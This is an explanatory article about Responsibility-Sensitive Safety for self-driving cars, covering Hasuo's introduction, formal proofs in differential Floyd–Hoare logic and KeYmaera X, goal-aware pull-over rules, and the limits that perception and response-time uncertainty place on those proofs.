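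Their remedy is to divide the conditions in which a car may operate into small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and to prove safety within each region using its worst-case values. The car estimates which region it is in and can switch early, for example by slowing down before a bridge in near-freezing weather. Hasuo's framework would then need a separate rule for each region, making the list of rules much longer. The proofs stay exact, but the car's choice of region is only probably correct.

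### What the car cannot see or foresee

A car that keeps the rules can still crash even if its sensors work and nobody else misbehaves. The road may be icy, the software may misread the road's layout, or an obstruction may force the car onto ground that no rule covers.

A more general objection, again to provably safe driving and not to Hasuo in particular, is that safety in an open world cannot be proved. A car can allow for ordinary measurement noise, but no known method guarantees that it will notice when something is unlike anything in its training data, which it must do before it can respond cautiously. Its predictions of how others will move cannot be guaranteed either, since toddlers, kangaroos and riders of newly invented vehicles do not move within agreed limits.

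Defenders of RSS can answer that it guarantees only that a car will not cause a crash as long as stated assumptions hold. On this view, progress means needing fewer or weaker assumptions. But somebody still has to show, by means other than the proofs, that the assumptions hold on actual roads, and that is most of the difficulty.

Hasuo devotes a short section of his paper to perception and treats it as work still to be done. He accepts that a car may use wrong values in a safety condition when it misjudges a position or fails to recognise an object, and he calls machine learning a big source of such errors. He points to research on making rules tolerant of error, using a neural network's confidence scores, and looking for contradictions between different kinds of sensor, but he does not discuss road surfaces.

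An error with a known limit is easy to allow for. Suppose the measured gap may be wrong by 1 metre and the front car's measured speed by 0.5 m/s. Assuming the worst case for both raises the required gap at 20 m/s from 34.1 to 36.4 metres, and the proof still holds. A margin like this doesn't help when the system fails to detect a car, because it then has no gap to measure.

The response time is uncertain too. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) adapts RSS to a car whose response time varies. It builds on Mobileye's 2017 definitions and does not discuss Hasuo's account. The car can send some of its computing over a mobile network to an outside server, which saves energy but delays its reactions. In 500 simulation runs, Dehler and colleagues measured how long the car took to react to an object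 that suddenly appeared. In 99 per cent of cases, it reacted within 0.319 seconds when it computed on board and within 0.450 seconds when it used the server.

A "guarded" state lies between safe and dangerous. In this state the gap between the cars is too small for the server's slower response time but large enough for the car to switch back to its own computer, which takes about 0.054 seconds, and then respond. With Hasuo's sample values and both cars at 20 m/s, the car could use the server freely when the gap is above 38.8 metres. Between 36.4 and 38.8 metres it would prepare to switch back, and below 36.4 metres it would switch and brake.

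In eight test drives on public roads, Dehler and colleagues counted seven occasions when the guarded state prevented an unnecessary switch and six when it gave the car time to prepare for one. On four other occasions, the situation went straight from safe to dangerous. In simulation, the car spent less time using the server in dangerous situations than under two earlier methods, though the researchers used RSS itself to define which situations were dangerous.

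The theorem requires ρ to be the longest possible response time, but some responses take longer than the 99th percentile. Dehler and colleagues calculate that this would happen about once every ten seconds in a system running ten times a second. They consider this acceptable because the next cycle follows a tenth of a second later and will very probably be on time. That may well be good engineering, but it replaces a premise of the proof with a probability estimate.

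## Formal proofs after 2022 and the reception of the paper

Hasuo proved with pen and paper that the following distance is safe. Readers check such a proof step by step, and they have to accept some steps on sight, such as the worst case that he calls obvious. In a formal proof, the author writes every statement in a symbolic language with fixed rules of inference, so a program can check each step by applying the rules alone. In his 2023 slides, Hasuo lists errors and poor traceability as the weaknesses of pen-and-paper proofs. Both get worse with more vehicles because there are more cases to consider. The single-lane proof had four patterns of speeds, and a lane change among three other cars produces many more cases.

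### How unexplored the logic of RSS was

When Hasuo called the logical side of RSS "largely unexplored" in June 2022, he knew of one attempt to formalise RSS. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) restates the rules exactly for any number of cars on a straight road and identifies a couple of inconsistencies in Mobileye's definitions. It also sets five problems for verification software. Four are about whether cars that follow the rules stay safe and keep making progress, with and without small disturbances, and the fifth is about traffic in which some cars ignore the rules. The team examined nine automatic tools for systems that combine software with physical motion and found that none could express the problems.

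That result concerns tools that work without human help. Roohi and colleagues thought their definitions were precise enough for PVS or Lean, theorem provers in which a person can guide the proof and the program checks it. Hasuo also favoured interactive provers and suggested KeYmaera X, which handles programs and continuous motion together.

Hasuo did not mention a second attempt to formalise RSS. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) expressed part of RSS in a deontic logic, a logic of obligation. The usual logic of necessity doesn't suit duties, because whatever is necessary is also true, but drivers often fail to do what they ought to. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas derived from their version of the rules that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident, and concluded that the rules need refinement. They also wrote a program that checks whether a model of a controller has a given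 obligation. They study what the duties imply, so their work is closest to Hasuo's responsibility requirement, which he argued only informally.

Strauss and Mitsch point out that Mitsch, Loos and Platzer had already used an equivalent of the RSS distance formula for adaptive cruise control in 2012, five years before Mobileye's paper, in work on verifying freeway traffic. Hasuo's description was therefore fair for RSS as a general scheme of rules and duties, but less so for its simplest case. It was also soon out of date, because a journal published his own group's logic for RSS four weeks after he posted the introduction.

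### A logic for manoeuvres

Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, introduced differential Floyd–Hoare logic, or dFHL. It extends Hoare's logic for ordinary programs with differential equations, which describe how positions and speeds change continuously. A dFHL statement has the form {A} α {B} : S, and its parts correspond to a safety rule as follows:

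- A, the precondition, is the safety condition.
- α, the program, is the proper response together with the equations of motion.
- B, the postcondition, is what the car must have achieved at the end, such as standing still on the shoulder.
- S, which must be true throughout, is the absence of a collision or something stricter, such as keeping the RSS distance.

The statement is valid if α, started in any state where A is true, always terminates with B true at the end and S true throughout. Without B, this is essentially Hasuo's safety requirement. The statement has no separate part for his responsibility requirement, so whoever writes it has to use B or S to express duties such as not cutting in recklessly.

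For car-following, the program is the rear car's worst case from Hasuo's proof, in which the car accelerates fully for the response time and then brakes comfortably to a halt. In *Formal Verification of Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) prove this program safe with an invariant, a statement that remains true while the cars move. The invariant is that the gap is at least the distance the formula requires for the remaining response time.

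Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 35 metres, which is 0.87 metres more than Hasuo's sample values require. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second. The required distance also shrinks by 5 centimetres, because the rear car has 0.2 seconds of response time left, so the spare 0.87 metres remains. If the front car brakes less hard, the spare distance grows. The required distance is never negative, so the rear car cannot pass the front one.

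This argument does not require listing speed patterns or finding the moment when the gap is smallest, and it covers everything the front car may do within its limits. However, the program sets the rear car's behaviour during the response time to the worst case, so half of the step that Hasuo calls obvious remains outside the formal proof.

In his slides, Hasuo describes dFHL as theoretically close to differential dynamic logic, the basis of KeYmaera X, but simplified to help people who write proofs.

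### Pulling over in an emergency

Goal-aware RSS uses the postcondition to require that the car reach a goal as well as avoid a crash. The group's main example is an emergency stop on a three-lane road. The subject vehicle is in lane 1 and must stop at a given point in lane 3, the shoulder. One vehicle is ahead of it in lane 1, and two more are in lane 2, one behind the other. A car that only avoids collisions may keep braking for nearby vehicles and never get the chance to change lanes.

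The group splits the manoeuvre into stages: preparing in lane 1, changing to lane 2, changing to the shoulder, and stopping. The car can enter lane 2 either between the two vehicles there or behind both, which gives two chains of stages. To merge between them, it must first make room between itself and both vehicles and match the speed of the one in front. To merge behind them, it drops back and slows to the minimum speed. Each stage has its own short responses, made up of periods of accelerating, cruising and braking.

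The group then works out the conditions backwards from the goal. Suppose, for illustration, that the car travels at 10 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and takes 3 seconds to change lanes. It needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it must be on the shoulder at least that far before the stopping point. It must then begin to leave lane 2 at least 42.5 metres before the point, and lane 1 at least 72.5 metres before it. Each stage adds requirements about the gaps to other vehicles. Working back to the start of the chain gives a condition on present positions and speeds, which a safety rule must have under Hasuo's definition. The finished rule applies if the condition of at least one chain is true, and its response is to carry out that chain.

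The National Institute of Informatics said in 2022 that this workflow and its software could produce a rule for a complex scenario in a few weeks. That is quick for such a proof, but slow if there are a huge number of scenarios, as Hasuo says.

Hasuo's slides compare three versions of a simulated car. In one scenario, the version without any safety rule cut in dangerously. The version with the original RSS rule drove safely but never reached the shoulder. The version with the goal-aware rule braked, merged behind the other vehicle and stopped where it should. In a second scenario, all three arrived safely, and the goal-aware version was the fastest because a proof showed that it could safely accelerate and merge in front.

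The goal-aware rule assumes that the other vehicles keep a constant speed, but real drivers often don't. Eberhart and colleagues therefore added a second layer in their work on safety architectures. If another vehicle changes speed, the car falls back on the ordinary following-distance rule, which prevents a collision but doesn't guarantee arrival. The car returns to the goal-aware plan once that is safe again.

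They tested this design in simulation with a research planner from Mazda, which generates many short candidate paths at each step and picks the one that scores best. There were no collisions, and the subject vehicle reached its stopping point whenever the other vehicles did not brake. In one run, the target was 120 metres ahead, and the subject vehicle started at 14 m/s and the others at 10 m/s. The subject vehicle first accelerated to merge between the two vehicles in lane 2, but the front one braked at 3 m/s² from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds into the run, slowing to 4 m/s. The subject vehicle braked in its own lane and, because its first plan was no longer safe, then merged behind both vehicles and stopped at the target.

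Eberhart and colleagues do not report how many simulations they ran. The simulations matter because the proof for the complete controller gives a weaker guarantee of arrival than of collision avoidance. If the other vehicles keep their speed, any run that ends does so at the stopping point, but the proof does not rule out the car switching between controllers forever. Eberhart and colleagues also describe counters and timers that force the switching to stop.

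*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses *Goal-aware RSS* as a case study and models its pull-over scenario in Event-B. In this method, a developer adds detail to a model in steps and proves that each step is consistent with the one before.

### An intersection rule found by a program

In the pull-over case, people designed the stages and derived the conditions with software support. Haydon and colleagues instead had a program find the safety condition for a given response. In their scenario, traffic drives on the left and two vehicles meet at a junction on a green light. The subject vehicle is turning right across the path of an oncoming car. Its response is to stop as quickly as possible, which may leave it in the oncoming car's path.

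The researchers drew a separate small diagram for each vehicle's position, speed and response timer, and the program combined the six diagrams into one model of the junction. It then worked backwards from the states to avoid, in which both vehicles are in the area where their paths cross. After a couple of minutes it produced a condition on the two vehicles' positions and speeds. People supplied some simple facts to help it, such as that the car's speed is not negative.

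Haydon and colleagues tested whether the condition was too cautious by simulating 2,916 starting situations, each with eight behaviours of the oncoming car, for a total of 23,328 runs.

| | Condition true | Condition false |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in at least one of the eight runs | 0 | 558 |
| No collision in any run | 2,296 | 62 |

So the danger was real in 90 per cent of the situations where the condition was false. Some of the other 62 may also be dangerous, since the oncoming car could behave in ways that none of the eight runs covered. In some situations only a few of the eight runs ended in a crash, and the car would have passed a test that happened to leave out those behaviours.

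The zero in the table is weaker evidence about real junctions because the simulator used the proof's assumptions, including that the oncoming driver brakes on seeing a car in the way. The condition also covers only one response. When it is false, the car might still be safe if it accelerated out of the junction, but that would need a separate rule.

### Proofs from outside the group

Strauss and Mitsch, at Carnegie Mellon University, verified the RSS following distance in KeYmaera X in 2023. Their model lets both cars repeatedly choose any acceleration within their limits, so the rear car's worst-case behavior is no longer fixed in advance. Their invariant requires that the rear car would stop behind the front car even if the rear car braked at its minimum rate and the front car at its maximum.

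They also proved that this is the smallest safe distance under its assumptions. At any shorter distance, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. For example, with Hasuo's sample values and both cars at 20 m/s, a gap of 33 metres is about 1.1 metres too short. A designer who wants cars to follow more closely must change the assumptions.

The same paper covers two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both must brake. It leaves sideways motion open, and so omits a large part of RSS, including cutting in. The proofs for motion along the road don't carry over directly, because a car must stop and change gear before it reverses but can drift left and then right without stopping.

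KeYmaera X could not finish the proofs unaided. The arithmetic is decidable in principle but would have taken too long, so Strauss and Mitsch broke it into smaller lemmas by hand. This supports Hasuo's view that a person should be able to guide the prover. They then translated simple controllers into Python in a way that preserves the safety proof, and derived monitors that compare a running car with the model. In one simulation, a faulty controller accelerated for one step too long, and the monitor raised an alarm while the proper response could still have prevented the crash.

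Wolff and colleagues have also worked on RSS in Isabelle/HOL, one of the proof assistants Hasuo cited as models for tool support.

Even a machine-checked proof needs careful reading, because the prover checks a file and not the published page. The distance formula that Strauss and Mitsch print lacks the ρ² after ½ a_max. Without it, the gap would be too short for response times above one second and longer than necessary for those below, so the prover should have rejected the printed version. Similarly, the text of the group's introduction to dFHL allows the front car to brake at up to b_max, but the formal example allows only b_min. Taken literally, the example does not cover a car ahead that makes an emergency stop.

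### Who cites the introduction

Hasuo posted a single version of his introduction. His group cited it as a preprint in 2023, and *eRSS-RAMP*, which describes a motion planner based on an extended form of RSS, did the same in 2024. A journal or conference version had therefore probably not appeared by then.

The group cites Hasuo's paper mainly as background. Haydon and colleagues refer readers to it for a fuller introduction to RSS and for the mild rules that RSS asks of pedestrians. Both they and Eberhart's team also cite it, along with Mobileye's paper, for the informal proof of the following distance, but cite the goal-aware paper for the formal proof. The group's introduction to dFHL, which Hasuo co-wrote, does not cite his earlier introduction.

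*eRSS-RAMP* lists Hasuo's paper among general references on RSS, next to the IEEE standard, the RSS software library and studies of the model's parameters. This suggests that some engineers who build planners have read it. Strauss and Mitsch do not cite it, although they used KeYmaera X, the prover Hasuo had suggested. Mitsch is one of the prover's developers, so it was a natural choice regardless of Hasuo's suggestion. There are too few citations to measure how many people read the paper, but they give no sign that it became the common starting point for different research communities that Hasuo wanted.

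Research on RSS continues. *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (2024) builds RSS into a logic of highway scenarios that guides a trajectory planner, and Dehler and colleagues extended Mobileye's definitions in 2026. Neither is evidence of interest in Hasuo's introduction. The goal-aware paper has also drawn attention, including from robotics and the drone industry, according to Eberhart and colleagues. The National Institute of Informatics was still presenting the group's formalisation at its 2025 open house, with a poster that credits the goal-aware paper. That paper came out a month after the introduction and contains the logic, a worked case and experiments, so researchers looking for a formal basis have less reason to cite the introduction.

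The group's later papers also develop only one of the two requirements that Hasuo named as his contribution. They prove the safety requirement for each new scenario but do not give the responsibility requirement a comparable formal treatment. Haydon and colleagues, for example, use responsibility only informally, to decide which vehicles to leave out of the model, such as those waiting at a red light.
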